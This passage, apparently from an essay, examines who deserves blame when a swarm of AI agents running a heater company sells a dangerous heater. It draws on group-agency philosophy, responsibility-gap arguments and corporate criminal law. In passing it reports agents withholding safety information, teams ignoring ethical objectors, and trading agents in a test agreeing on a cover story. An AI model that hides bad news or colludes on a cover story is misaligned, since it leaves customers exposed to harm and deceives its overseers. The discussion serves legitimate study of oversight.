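It is harder to know how far these results apply to a business that lasts for years. The sepsis team built one program and stopped, and its two targets were incompatible by design. Luna, by contrast, lost track of an attendance rule it had written months earlier, a failure that a short simulation would not have revealed. A lasting company also has time to notice its mistakes and add a safety lead. Evidence from real businesses is scarce because few yet connect their agents on purpose, as Reid and colleagues learned from talking to companies. The Cooperative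 AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence so far that any agent had tried to report or stop a misbehaving swarm.

The owner can partly make up for this by continuing to test after launch. Planting errors, as one would to check a human reviewer, would work here too. For example, once a week the owner could put a fictitious defective heater in the queue, block its actual sale, and see whether any of the forty agents objects.

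## Whether a swarm can be an agent that deserves blame

If a defective heater gets through anyway and burns down a house, the owner can repair the company's rules, but the customer will probably also want to blame someone. People often blame companies without knowing the name of anybody who works there, so the heater company itself is a candidate. (Blame for the humans behind it is a separate matter, and so is what a court would do.)

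### Acts that begin with members

The philosopher Manuel Velasquez thinks that companies never deserve moral blame, because only their members can begin an act, even if the company shapes what those members intend. In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), he traces a central argument for the opposite view to the fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that whatever is true of a whole is true of each part. Four people can carry a piano that none of them could lift alone, and this can be explained without supposing that there is a fifth carrier.

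*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes the distinction behind Velasquez's view. A person has intentions in the full sense because they exist in the person's conscious mind, whereas a group has only "as if" intentions. Either people are drawing an analogy with a human being, or someone, such as a legislature, has decided to treat the group as though it had intentions.

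On this view, an investigator at an ordinary company can trace the blame to a clerk or a manager, but at the heater company the same search ends with software. As far as anyone knows, X, Y and Z have no conscious minds, so by Velasquez's standard their intentions are also "as if", and nothing inside the company began the relisting in the way that blame requires. The investigator must then look outside the company, to the owner or a developer, or accept that the fire was morally an accident, like a lightning strike. This doesn't refute Velasquez, since some harms are nobody's fault, but his view is much easier to accept for companies where the search always leads to a person.

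### French's flow chart

Peter French gave the best-known argument on the other side in 1979. He argued that a company has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules about which decisions count as the company's own. Suppose three directors vote to open a factory, each for a personal reason such as earning a bonus or annoying a rival. The structure turns their votes into a decision that the company made for its own reason, such as a policy of growth. French concluded that companies are full moral persons.

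The heater company has such a structure, and it is more exact than that of most human firms because the chart and the rules are in code. The company's policy is to sell repaired heaters that have a certificate and no open complaints. Its recorded answers were that this heater met both conditions, so the company relisted it for a reason. The argument does not depend on what X, Y and Z are made of.

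However, the same argument would apply to a ticket gate, which also has a rule and opens because a ticket is valid. Nobody blames the gate when a thief walks through with a stolen ticket. French's structure helps to establish whose decision something was, which the law also has to establish for companies, but whether the decision-maker can deserve blame depends on what else it can do.

### The discursive dilemma

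Christian List and Philip Pettit start from how groups form judgements. A repaired heater may go on sale only if it meets two conditions. Each checker answers whether it meets each one, and the two answers together imply a verdict on the sale. The last column shows these implied verdicts, which the company never asked the checkers to give.

| Checking agent | Is the repair certified? | Are there no open complaints? | Are both true, so that the heater may go on sale? |
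|---|---|---|---|
| X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Y | Yes | No | No |
| Z | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each checker's views are consistent, but a company that adopted every majority view would contradict itself by holding that the repair is certified, that there are no complaints, and that these two claims are not both true. Legal scholars had already noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. Pettit named the general problem the discursive dilemma.

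List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that a cleverer way of counting votes would not solve it. Suppose the company wants a rule that works however the checkers vote, gives each of them equal weight, treats all questions alike, and always produces a complete and consistent set of answers. For three checkers, a short proof shows that no such rule exists:

1. Under such a rule, the company's answer to a question depends only on how many checkers say yes.
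2. If two checkers hold that the repair is certified, one holds that it is not. The company must accept exactly one of these claims, so two yes votes and one yes vote have to produce opposite answers.
3. In the table, each condition has two yes votes and the combination has one. If two votes are enough and one is not, the company accepts both conditions but rejects the combination. If one vote is enough and two are not, it accepts the combination but rejects both conditions. It contradicts itself either way.

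List and Pettit (2004) later compared the result with Kenneth Arrow's famous theorem about combining people's preferences.

A company that has to stay consistent must therefore give something up. It can vote on the conditions and derive the verdict, as the heater company did, and sell a heater that two of its three checkers would have held back. It can vote only on the verdict, but it can't tell the technician which condition failed. It can let one checker decide everything, or require unanimity and often reach no verdict.

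The company can even accept something that every member rejects. Suppose there is a third condition, a test at full power, and each checker doubts a different one of the three. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the company sells a heater that all three checkers would have refused.

So "the company judges that this heater may go on sale" cannot mean that most of its checkers judge that it may. This rules out the simple view that attributing a belief to a group is just an indirect way of attributing it to the members. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) quotes the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who held this view. In Quinton's example, the working class is determined to resist a law if all or most workers are.

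The theorem does not show that the company has a mind. The votes and the rule still determine everything the company accepts, and a spreadsheet could apply the rule. Velasquez could accept all of this and reply that the members produced the result together, as the four people moved the piano. The dilemma also arises only when members disagree. If X, Y and Z were copies that always gave the same answers, the majority's answers would be as consistent as theirs, and the company would look more like one agent run three times.

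List (2021) has another argument that some groups are agents. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on both. Social scientists explain what firms and states do by attributing beliefs and goals to them. List argues that if they can't explain the behaviour otherwise, they have a provisional reason to think the beliefs and goals are real, just as physicists have reason to believe in gravity. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts this view with one based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, in which individuals align their intentions with one another.

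List's argument is harder to judge for a swarm. An investigator can read the prompts of all forty agents and rerun their decisions, so explaining the swarm's behaviour through its members is more feasible than it would be for a human firm. But when the agents make 40,000 decisions a day, "the company is trying to clear its stock before winter" may still be the only explanation anyone can use.

### Three conditions for blame

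Being an agent is not enough to deserve blame. A dog pursues goals, but nobody holds it morally responsible for stealing food. Pettit set out three conditions for holding a group responsible in a 2007 article, *Responsibility Incorporated*, and developed them with List in their book *Group Agency* (2011). The group must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and control which one it takes.

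The heater company clearly faced a significant choice, since a faulty heater can kill people.

It is much less clear that the company could judge that choice. Its agents could probably write a sensible paragraph about fire risk if asked, but the procedure contains only two factual questions and no step for raising whether selling the heater would be wrong. A group does not automatically have the abilities of its members. The teams that Shen and colleagues tested, for example, ignored members who objected on ethical grounds.

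List also requires that the group have the information needed to judge a choice, or at least reasonable access to it. The heater company probably meets this requirement, because one of its own agents had the overheating reports.

So the company could have learned of the danger, but its procedure had no step for judging whether to take the risk. Whether this excuses the company depends on who could have added that step. If the agents were free to propose a third question and never did, the company had the ability and failed to use it, much as a negligent person does. If only the owner could change the procedure, the owner seems to be at fault.

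List borrows Pettit's word "conversable" for something that people can challenge with moral reasons and that can respond to those reasons. Language models are good at discussing reasons but do not always act on what they say. Claudius's ban on discount codes, for example, was short-lived. An agent that any customer can persuade also fails the test, because it responds to bad reasons as readily as to good ones. The owner of a swarm could measure this by giving the whole company good and bad arguments for the same change and counting how often each kind changes what the company does.

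Control is a puzzle for every group, because its members carry out everything it does. Pettit compares a group to a closed flask of boiling water. When the flask cracks, one molecule hits the weak point, but the heat made it almost certain that some molecule would. A company can similarly control an act by making it almost certain that some member will perform it.

The owner of the heater company could test the swarm for this kind of control by replacing X, Y and Z with agents built on other models, giving them the same papers, and rerunning the relisting many times. If the heater nearly always goes on sale, the company controlled the result. If the result changes with the agents, the company's control was weaker. The owner's power to shut the company down does not show that the company lacked control, because shareholders can wind up an ordinary company too.

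### The ferry

Pettit argues for holding groups responsible because, in some disasters, the blame that individuals deserve seems too small for the harm done. In 1987 a car ferry, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, sank in the English Channel and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found that the ferry company was sloppy from top to bottom. Yet, as List recounts, the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm.

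Pettit argues that if a group meets the three conditions, people should hold it responsible even when every member has a good excuse. Otherwise people could arrange their organisations so that every member always had an excuse. He also thinks blame can improve a group that does not yet fully meet the conditions. Similarly, parents sometimes help teenagers become more responsible by treating them as slightly more responsible than they are.

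The first part of this applies well to the heater fire. Y reported an open complaint, so it is hard to see what Y did wrong, and the same may be true of most of the other agents. The comparison with teenagers fits less well, because blame will not change a swarm unless a person or one of the agents puts the criticism into a prompt, a memory or the training data. A human firm can improve when it is blamed because the people in it read the newspapers, feel ashamed and change the rules.

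List warns that, in cases like the ferry, a group is not responsible just because individuals deserve too little blame to match the harm, even if that shortfall is unwelcome. He imagines a freak stampede in a town centre that injures people although the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved reasonably. There may be no blame to assign. The crowd is too disorganised to deserve any, just as a hurricane deserves none even when its victims have nobody else to blame. The heater company therefore deserves blame only if it meets the conditions itself.

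### Social and electronic hardware

List regards a group agent as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on social hardware, with votes and procedures in place of a robot's circuits. A swarm combines social and electronic hardware, since its members are electronic but organised in a social structure. He argues that if a well-organised company can be morally responsible, having electronic parts does not in principle rule out responsibility. He did not claim in 2021 that any existing AI system met the conditions for moral responsibility.

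List concedes that the comparison between human companies and AI systems is imperfect. A human company is made up of people, whereas people usually only design an AI system and start it. A human company might also be able to respond to moral reasons only because its members can, and a swarm has no human members. List replies that different mechanisms can produce the same ability. A swarm could therefore be responsible, but someone would still have to show that a particular swarm can respond to moral reasons.

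He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes work only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on the responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply, calls the demand for "moral" AI too onerous because it is technically difficult to meet and there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. It adds that transferring responsibility fills the gap only if holding the group responsible is already justified on separate grounds.

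Fourie classifies agency by whether it is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. These are the eight combinations, with the status Fourie gives each:

| Who acts | Example | As a moral agent | As a legal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human | A competent adult | Conventional | Conventional |
| A human group | A nation; joint authors of a libel | Contested | Contested |
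| One non-human | An animal or an AI system | Controversial | Controversial |
| A non-human group | A company or a state | Contested | Conventional |

If a swarm counts as a non-human group, its claim to moral agency is only contested, while the claim of each agent in it is controversial. It would be odd if forty agents with doubtful claims gained a stronger one just by forming a company. Fourie's examples of non-human groups are companies and states, which are made up of people, so the swarm's claim is probably weaker than the label suggests. The separate columns are more useful, because lawmakers can use them to decide what a swarm may legally do without first settling whether it is a moral agent.

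Most existing AI-run organisations include both humans and AI. Luna's shop, for example, has human clerks. Philosophers have begun to discuss such cases. David Storrs-Fox opened the University of Oxford's 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* with a talk on whether a mixed group can be blameworthy.

### Guilt, borrowed aims and copies

As far as anyone knows, a swarm feels nothing, so it cannot feel guilty about the fire or suffer from a punishment. The owner would ultimately pay any fine, and deleting Y would not take away anything it would miss.

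List replies that responsibility requires judgement and control, which he thinks something could have without any experiences. He does think that something must be conscious, or at least have the potential to be, to matter for its own sake and have rights on that basis. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela similarly holds that some groups can be morally responsible although they have no feelings of their own.

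This reply covers only part of what people mean by blame. To blame a company is partly to demand that it explain itself and change, and a swarm might be able to do both. But many people also think that a wrongdoer deserves to feel bad, and nothing without feelings can deserve that. When people blame a human-run company, its directors and employees can at least feel guilty on its behalf. If blame requires the ability to feel guilt, a swarm cannot deserve it, however well its members reason.

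A swarm's aims also come from outside. The owner wrote the prompts and other companies trained the models, so the aim of selling heaters might be the owner's rather than the swarm's. But founders choose the aims of ordinary companies too. List compares designers to parents, who do much to shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults.

The comparison with parents is weaker once the company is running. Parents cannot rewrite the values of a thirty-year-old, but the heater company's owner can rewrite Y's instructions in a minute. If the owner adjusts the prompts every week, the company is close to a tool. If the owner leaves a general aim in place for years and lets the agents work out what it requires, the decisions are more plausibly the company's own. Even then, List thinks people can remain responsible for operating, authorising or designing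 an AI system.

It is also unclear where a swarm begins and ends. Fourie describes enactivism, which bases agency on the way living things maintain themselves and requires an agent to set its own boundaries. Its supporters have concluded that current language models are not agents. The heater company would fail this test because its owner decides which agents belong to it. Most ordinary companies would also fail, because their boundaries depend on contracts and registers. This suggests that the test is too strict for anyone who thinks companies can be responsible.

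Copying creates a more specific problem. Suppose that after the fire the owner duplicates the whole company, including its records, and runs one copy in Spain and the other in Canada. Both have a record of relisting the heater. If each copy deserves all the blame, copying has doubled it, but if neither deserves any, an owner could clear a company's name by copying it. Human firms that split up raise a similar question, but they split slowly and usually leave documents showing which part took over what. Even without an answer, critics can reasonably demand that both copies change the faulty voting rule they share.

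### A constitution or a market

In another version of this case, there is no company, and each of the same forty agents works for a different owner. One repairs heaters, several issue certificates and others resell the heaters, and they deal with one another through an online marketplace. The same heater still reaches the customer and burns down the house.

| What someone does | Swarm with a fixed constitution | Loose market of agents |
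|---|---|---|
| Asks why the heater was on sale | The company can give one answer, based on its rules and votes | Each agent can explain only its own deal |
| Points out a contradiction | A procedure can reopen the decision | Two agents can disagree for ever |
| Replaces half the agents | The policy stays the same | Conduct depends on who is trading |
| Shows that heaters are overheating | The company can stop all sales | Each seller decides alone |

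Like List's crowd of pedestrians, the market produces results that nobody chose, and nothing in it could weigh a moral reason on behalf of the whole. Cooperation alone would not make it a group agent. List's striking workers, for example, act together but remain separate agents. The trading agents that agreed on a cover story in the tests by Onyame and colleagues may have been acting together in that sense. If so, any fault would belong to each of them and not to a group.

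A constitution turns a swarm into a plausible group agent only if it includes a way to notice and settle conflicts. The heater company has fixed roles and a voting rule, but it never compares the result with what its checkers would conclude. The owner could have added one question, "Would you sell this heater?", and required the checkers to reopen the case whenever most of them answered no. That would have stopped the sale and made the company a slightly better candidate for blame the next time something went wrong.

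The better a swarm can examine its own decisions, the more reasonable it is to blame it, so an owner who wanted an organisation that nobody could blame would keep its agents loosely connected. To address this problem in human organisations, List proposes that regulators let a powerful group operate in a high-stakes setting only if its structure allows it to be held responsible. The marketplace would fail that test, and a customer who wanted to blame someone for the fire would have to consider the agents' owners and whoever runs the site.

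## When nobody seems to be to blame

The owner of the heater company has a reasonable defence. The relisting was one of about 40,000 decisions the company made that day. The owner did not see it, did not know about the overheating reports, and had no particular reason to distrust the three checking agents. The developer that built the agents and the supplier that trained their model can say much the same. If all three are right, a customer has lost a house and no human deserves blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

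Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He starts with a candle. Someone who lights it in the normal way and burns the house down is responsible, because everybody knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible instead. Similarly, when a manufacturer explains in a manual what a complicated machine will do, the user gains control of the machine and becomes responsible for it.

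A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, which costs the executive's firm a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own program since delivery.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about weapons. In his example, a robot aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, for reasons of its own. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong people, and it has learned from experience since they finished it. The officer who sent it did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people took seriously. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders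 do not control but are too young to be fully responsible for them.

Applied to the heater fire, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they could foresee and control what caused it.
2. No human could foresee or control the relisting.
3. The agents, and the company they make up, are not fit targets for blame.
4. The fire calls for blame all the same.
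5. So the fire calls for blame that nobody deserves.

Matthias concludes from this that society will have to change its morals and laws, because he thinks it can't do without learning machines. Sparrow concludes that armies shouldn't use the weapons, because a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it.

A swarm that could weigh moral reasons might be an exception to premise 3, though the heater company is a weak candidate. Even for a stronger candidate, blaming the swarm could become an excuse to stop looking for the people behind it. Making AI systems legal persons might have a similar effect.

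### Three excuses

Premise 2 covers several people, and their excuses are not equally good.

| Who | The excuse | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | "I never saw this decision" | The owner chose the voting rule, or knew that nobody was reading the complaints |
| Developer | "The agents worked as I described, and the owner decided how to use them" | The developer knew that its agents often fail to pass on bad news, and didn't tell the owner |
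| Model supplier | "I trained a general model and have never heard of this company" | The supplier hid test results showing that the model overlooks safety problems |

The owner's excuse looks weakest. X, Y and Z answered two questions, and a fixed rule combined their answers. Matthias says that when a person can read a program line by line, its errors are always the programmer's. By that standard, the voting rule was a conventional programming error, and whoever wrote it is responsible.

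The excuse is stronger in the case of the two agents that did not share their information. Nobody told them to withhold it, and nobody could have deduced from their prompts that they would. But the owner could have noticed that no rule required them to share it.

### Many hands

A responsibility gap is easy to confuse with the older problem of many hands. Thompson (1980) used that name in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* for the difficulty of holding any official responsible for a government's decisions when so many officials contribute to them.

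If the owner had ignored a warning about the voting rule, the developer had skipped a test, and the supplier had exaggerated how reliable its model was, each would be partly at fault. The difficulty would be finding those faults and dividing the blame. In a responsibility gap, even a perfect investigation would find nobody at fault.

Thompson (2017) thinks investigators give up too easily. *Designing Responsibility* rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same, because it would clear everybody. So the owner cannot escape blame by pointing out that any other owner would have used the same voting rule. Thompson concedes that the blame individuals deserve can still seem too small for the harm, as it did after the ferry disaster.

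Some investigators also choose not to name anyone. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 avoided blaming individuals, and one of its chairs later said that a list of culprits would have split the commission. So if an inquiry into the heater fire named nobody, that would be weak evidence of a responsibility gap.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the two problems can also combine. Long before machine learning, bureaucracies and companies caused harms with no clear culprit. AI increases the number of parties involved and gives each of them a better excuse, because it is hard to predict and explain.

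### Foreseeing the kind of harm

One reply is that the owner may be to blame even though they could not foresee this relisting. According to Thompson, an executive can be to blame without having foreseen what a particular subordinate would do, as long as the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Similarly, someone who speeds through a village is to blame for hitting a child even if they did not know which child would step into the road.

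The owner of the heater company could have known how often to expect this kind of mistake and whether reviews were worth their cost. In the invented figures used earlier to price human reviews, one relisting in 10,000 contained a costly error. At ten relistings a day, the owner should expect such an error about once every 1,000 days, or a little less than three years. A proper review of each relisting cost $15 and was worth $100. An owner who knew this and still skipped the reviews was at fault before any heater caught fire.

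Matthias rejects this kind of answer in a footnote. He says that knowing 97% of lifts work almost perfectly is no guarantee against an error, so it does not help to settle who is responsible for one. This seems too quick, because people often blame one another for taking risks, even though the outcome of a risk is never guaranteed. In another footnote he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He calls this "a different point", but a customer whose house has burned could reasonably consider it the main point.

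Sparrow's answer is better. He agrees that an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that shells will miss, and is responsible if they do. But he thinks a weapon that picks its own targets is more than an inaccurate gun, so at some point the officer would be taking the blame for a decision the machine made. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, which weakens his argument. Most people would blame a commander who sent children into battle for much of what they did, because a commander should know that children can't be trusted with such choices.

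The reply is weaker when the owner was careful. Suppose the owner had tested the whole company with planted defects and paid for every review, and one dangerous heater still got through. Matthias describes a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no specialist. Its programmer makes it err towards false alarms, because a missed cancer is worse. When it frightens a healthy patient, the patient is harmed, but using the machine was probably still right. The gap therefore covers only accidents at well-run organisations, where it is less obvious that anyone *should* be to blame.

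### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that people can control an autonomous system without approving each of its acts, provided that the system meets two conditions.

The first is *tracking*. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in a situation, and to the facts those reasons depend on. The test is what the system would have done if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave good answers, but it based them on the background. Most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

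The heater company had the same flaw. Its checkers may have stopped many dangerous heaters, but they judged each heater by its paperwork, so a dangerous heater with good paperwork could go on sale.

The second condition is *tracing*. At least one human who designs or uses the system must understand both what it can do and that others may justly blame them for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them understands both, so nobody meets the condition. At the heater company, the developer might know the agents share only what a form asks for, while the owner, who expects to take the blame for any fire, assumes they share everything.

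An owner can check both conditions before opening for business. The owner can test tracking by planting defective heaters. To test tracing, someone could ask whoever expects to take the blame to explain how a complaint reaches the checking agents. If that person can't explain it, the company is not ready to open.

Meeting the conditions does not make an organisation good. An owner who told the agents to ignore complaints, knowing what would follow, would have full control and be to blame for the fire. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also leave open how responsive a system must be to people's reasons and whose reasons count most, which matters when the owner's wish for sales conflicts with the customer's wish for safety.

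The conditions also don't help much after a fire at a company that never met them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that there can then be a real gap in responsibility. But someone may be at fault for letting it arise. They argue that pilots have to check before a flight that the aircraft's systems will let them avoid a collision. If a pilot skips the check and the systems then take over, the pilot is responsible for the crash because of that omission. The owner of a swarm seems to be in a similar position on the day the swarm starts work.

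### Whether anything is lost

Perhaps a responsibility gap does no harm. *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022) asks what would be so bad about a future with much less human responsibility. If lightning had burned the house down, the customer would have claimed on the insurance and nobody would have looked for a culprit. Matthias notes that society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through insurance and taxes.

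In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher predicted a "retribution gap", in which people harmed by robots still want to see someone punished but nobody is a fit subject for punishment. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes the gap as an objection to using such robots in war. Danaher also worried that angry people might settle for a scapegoat. In later work, though, he argued that some gaps are welcome because they spare people the blame for tragic choices.

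Santoni de Sio and Mecacci share the worry about scapegoats and add two more. People who can count on having an excuse have less incentive to be careful, and victims become less likely to receive compensation. The law can address both problems without blaming anyone, by making a company pay for a harm that was nobody's fault, because the prospect of paying would encourage care.

Money can't replace everything, though. Sparrow argues that the relatives of someone killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were, and that denying them this treats the dead like vermin. The argument is persuasive for a killing but would be absurd for a late refund. The heater fire falls in between, and would be much closer to Sparrow's case if someone had died. So premise 4 is true of some harms an AI-run organisation might cause, but probably not of most.

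### Volunteers

Someone could also agree in advance to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever a group of military robots does. The owner of the heater company could make such a promise on the day the company opens.

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener objects that the promise cannot create blame. If the owner was at fault for the fire, the customer can blame the owner even without a promise. If not, blaming the owner would be a mistake, and the promise doesn't change that, just as nobody comes to deserve hatred by announcing that they do.

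Kiener thinks people can volunteer for something milder, which he calls answerability. They take on a duty to explain themselves to the people harmed, and sometimes to apologise. Unlike accountability, answerability does not require anyone to be able to impose consequences.

More recently, Kiener argued in *AI and Responsibility* that many people have this duty whether or not they volunteer for it. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver would insult the child's parents if he shrugged and called it bad luck. He owes them an answer, even if he can only say that he took care and it was beyond his control. Kiener concludes that anyone who helped cause a harm and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm has to answer for it. He calls this strict moral answerability and develops it at book length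 in Kiener (2025).

On this view, too many people are responsible for the heater fire. The owner and the developer have to answer for it, and the model supplier, the technician who signed the certificate, and whoever wrote the safety standard may have to as well. The customer can't realistically question them all, and picking one would be arbitrary. Kiener thinks volunteers are useful here, because it isn't unjust to question someone who has offered to answer.

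This describes the aftermath of an accident well, but it does not supply the blame in premise 4, since a person can have a duty to explain without having done anything wrong. Kiener replies that once everyone involved has to answer, defenders of the gap need to show what blame would add. He also expects the answers to sometimes reveal a fault, in which case blame is appropriate.

Volunteering can also be too easy. Thompson complains about officials who "take responsibility" and suffer no consequences. An owner could apologise sincerely after every fire without ever changing the voting rule.

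### Four gaps instead of one

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that the practice of holding others responsible is flexible enough to cover new kinds of machine. He is probably right that people will find some way to respond to a fire caused by a swarm. But they could respond badly, by blaming whichever employee was nearest.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "responsibility". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps that can occur separately. The heater examples are invented.

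| Gap | What is missing | In the heater case |
|---|---|---|
| **Culpability** | Anyone who deserves blame | The owner, the developer and the supplier all have good excuses |
| **Moral accountability** | Someone who can explain their reasons to the people affected | The owner can't tell the customer why the heater went back on sale |
| **Public accountability** | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | A safety agency approved the heater using a private firm's AI and doesn't know how it reached its answer |
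| **Active responsibility** | People who see preventing harm as their job and are able to do it | The developer leaves safety to the owner, and the owner leaves it to the agents |

In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Khomkhunsorn (2025) argues that AI leaves gaps in accountability and active responsibility but not in culpability. The heater case mostly fits this. The owner is probably to blame for running the company without anyone to read the complaints, but might still be unable to explain the relisting. Good logs and reruns would help explain it, but they wouldn't help much with active responsibility, because somebody still has to want to look at them.

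### Several delegations away

In the case so far, a human wrote the voting rule. Now suppose the owner told a lead agent only to clear the stock before winter. The lead agent started an operations agent, which wrote the voting rule and then started X, Y and Z. No human chose the rule or knew it existed.

This damages tracing most, because tracing needs one person who understands what the whole system can do, and each layer that an agent designs makes such a person harder to find. Tracking is more robust. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say it can hold no matter how many levels of software separate a person from the result. The owner can still test it by planting defective heaters.

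Harm is also harder to foresee, but more so for some people than for others. Anyone who sells repaired heaters can foresee a fire, however many agents are involved. The supplier of a model that thousands of businesses use can foresee that some of them will do some harm, but little more.

The owner can still volunteer to answer for the fire, but has less to say. "I told an agent to clear the stock" is true but explains almost nothing about this heater. Kiener would reply that even a tiny contribution to a harm leaves a person with a duty to answer for it, though perhaps a weaker one. The owner could at least explain why agents were free to write safety rules.

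That freedom is probably the best place to look for fault in a long chain. Thompson suggests that when too many people have contributed to a disaster, investigators should ask who designed the organisation, and who had the knowledge and power to change it but did not. He would also appoint someone to watch for such flaws who knows the organisation well enough to spot them and is independent enough to report them. In the heater company, a human let agents start other agents and set the rules for them. The owner could have required a person to approve any rule about safety. But if the developer's software allowed agents to write such rules by default, and its manual did not mention this, much of the blame moves to the developer, as it would to the manufacturer of a candle that explodes.

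## How the law finds fault in a company without people

A prosecutor may want to punish the heater company itself, whoever else is to blame. Most serious crimes require a harmful act and a guilty state of mind, such as knowledge or intention. A company has no hands or brain, so courts use attribution rules, which determine whose acts and thoughts count as the company's. Judges and legislators wrote nearly all of these rules for companies staffed by people.

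In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Diamantis (2021) describes two shortcuts behind the American approach to corporate fault. Lawmakers applied existing laws to companies as if they were people, instead of writing a separate code for them. They then treated the acts and thoughts of a company's employees as the company's own. In 1909 the US Supreme Court accepted that the law could punish a railway company for what its agents knew and intended.

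To compare the rules, suppose it is a crime to sell a heater knowing it is dangerous. One AI agent had the overheating reports and another had information about the changed part, but no human knew about the overheating or the change.

| Rule | Source of the company's state of mind | Could it convict the heater company? |
|---|---|---|
| **Vicarious liability** (United States) | Any employee acting within the job | No, because no employee knew |
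| **Identification** (United Kingdom) | The company's "directing mind" or, now, a senior manager | No, because the owner did not know |
| **Collective knowledge** (some US courts) | Everything the employees knew, added together | Only if the court counts agents as employees |
| **Corporate culture** (Australia) | The company's policies and practices | Perhaps, if they encouraged such sales |
| **Systems intentionality** (Australia) | The system the company adopted | Perhaps, if it kept the voting rule after several fires |
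| **Failure to prevent** (United Kingdom) | None needed | Only for a different offence, and only if a person committed the underlying crime |

### Borrowing from an employee

American courts hold an employer responsible for what its employees do in the course of their work. According to Diamantis, a company can be guilty even if the employee was disobeying orders. The employee must have meant to benefit the company, but this need not have been the main aim, and the company need not have gained anything. A court can therefore attribute the state of mind of any such employee, even a clerk, to the company.

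The owner is the only person whose knowledge a court could attribute to the heater company. The US Justice Department stated in a 1999 memo that a corporation "can only act through natural persons", and the company's AI agents, X, Y and Z, are not natural persons. The rule still works for organisations that combine people and agents. If a clerk at Luna's shop in San Francisco knowingly sold something dangerous, a court could attribute the clerk's knowledge to the shop. But a company that replaced its clerks with agents would reduce its exposure to prosecution without becoming any safer.

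In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and later charged the woman whose job was to monitor the car. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) use the case to warn that blame may fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control. The example is imperfect because the monitor seems to have been looking down at the time of the crash.

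### Looking for the directing mind

English courts traditionally treated only the faults of a company's most senior people as the company's own. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the reduced packs and charged a customer the full price. The shop's manager had failed to check. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that the manager of one shop was not the directing mind of Tesco, so his mistake was not the company's.

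This made large companies hard to convict, because their directors rarely know the details. Parliament has since widened the rule twice. From December 2023 a company could be guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud, if a senior manager committed it. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this to every criminal offence from 29 June 2026, if the manager was acting within their actual or apparent authority. Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds that "senior manager" covers anyone with a significant role in managing the organisation's activities or deciding how they are managed.

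Luna might qualify as a manager by its job description, but the manager must also commit a crime, and in law a program cannot do that. If a company has no human managers, the wider rule therefore leads back to the owner, as the old one did.

An owner is easy to find, so if the owner of the heater company had read the overheating reports and left the heater on sale, identification would work better than it did against Tesco. But an owner who reads less is then safer from prosecution. Courts limit this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) calls this "Nelsonian knowledge", after the admiral who put a telescope to his blind eye. An owner who switched off the complaint alerts to avoid seeing them would probably count as knowing what they contained, though one who missed them because there were 40,000 decisions a day to look at probably would not.

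### Adding up what everyone knew

The doctrine of collective knowledge seems to fit the heater company. In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), a customer kept withdrawing more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not report the withdrawals as the law required. A federal appeals court accepted that if three employees each knew one part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. In an earlier case, against the trucking company T.I.M.E.-D.C., a court had said that a company could not plead innocence on the ground that no single employee had enough of the information to understand what it meant.

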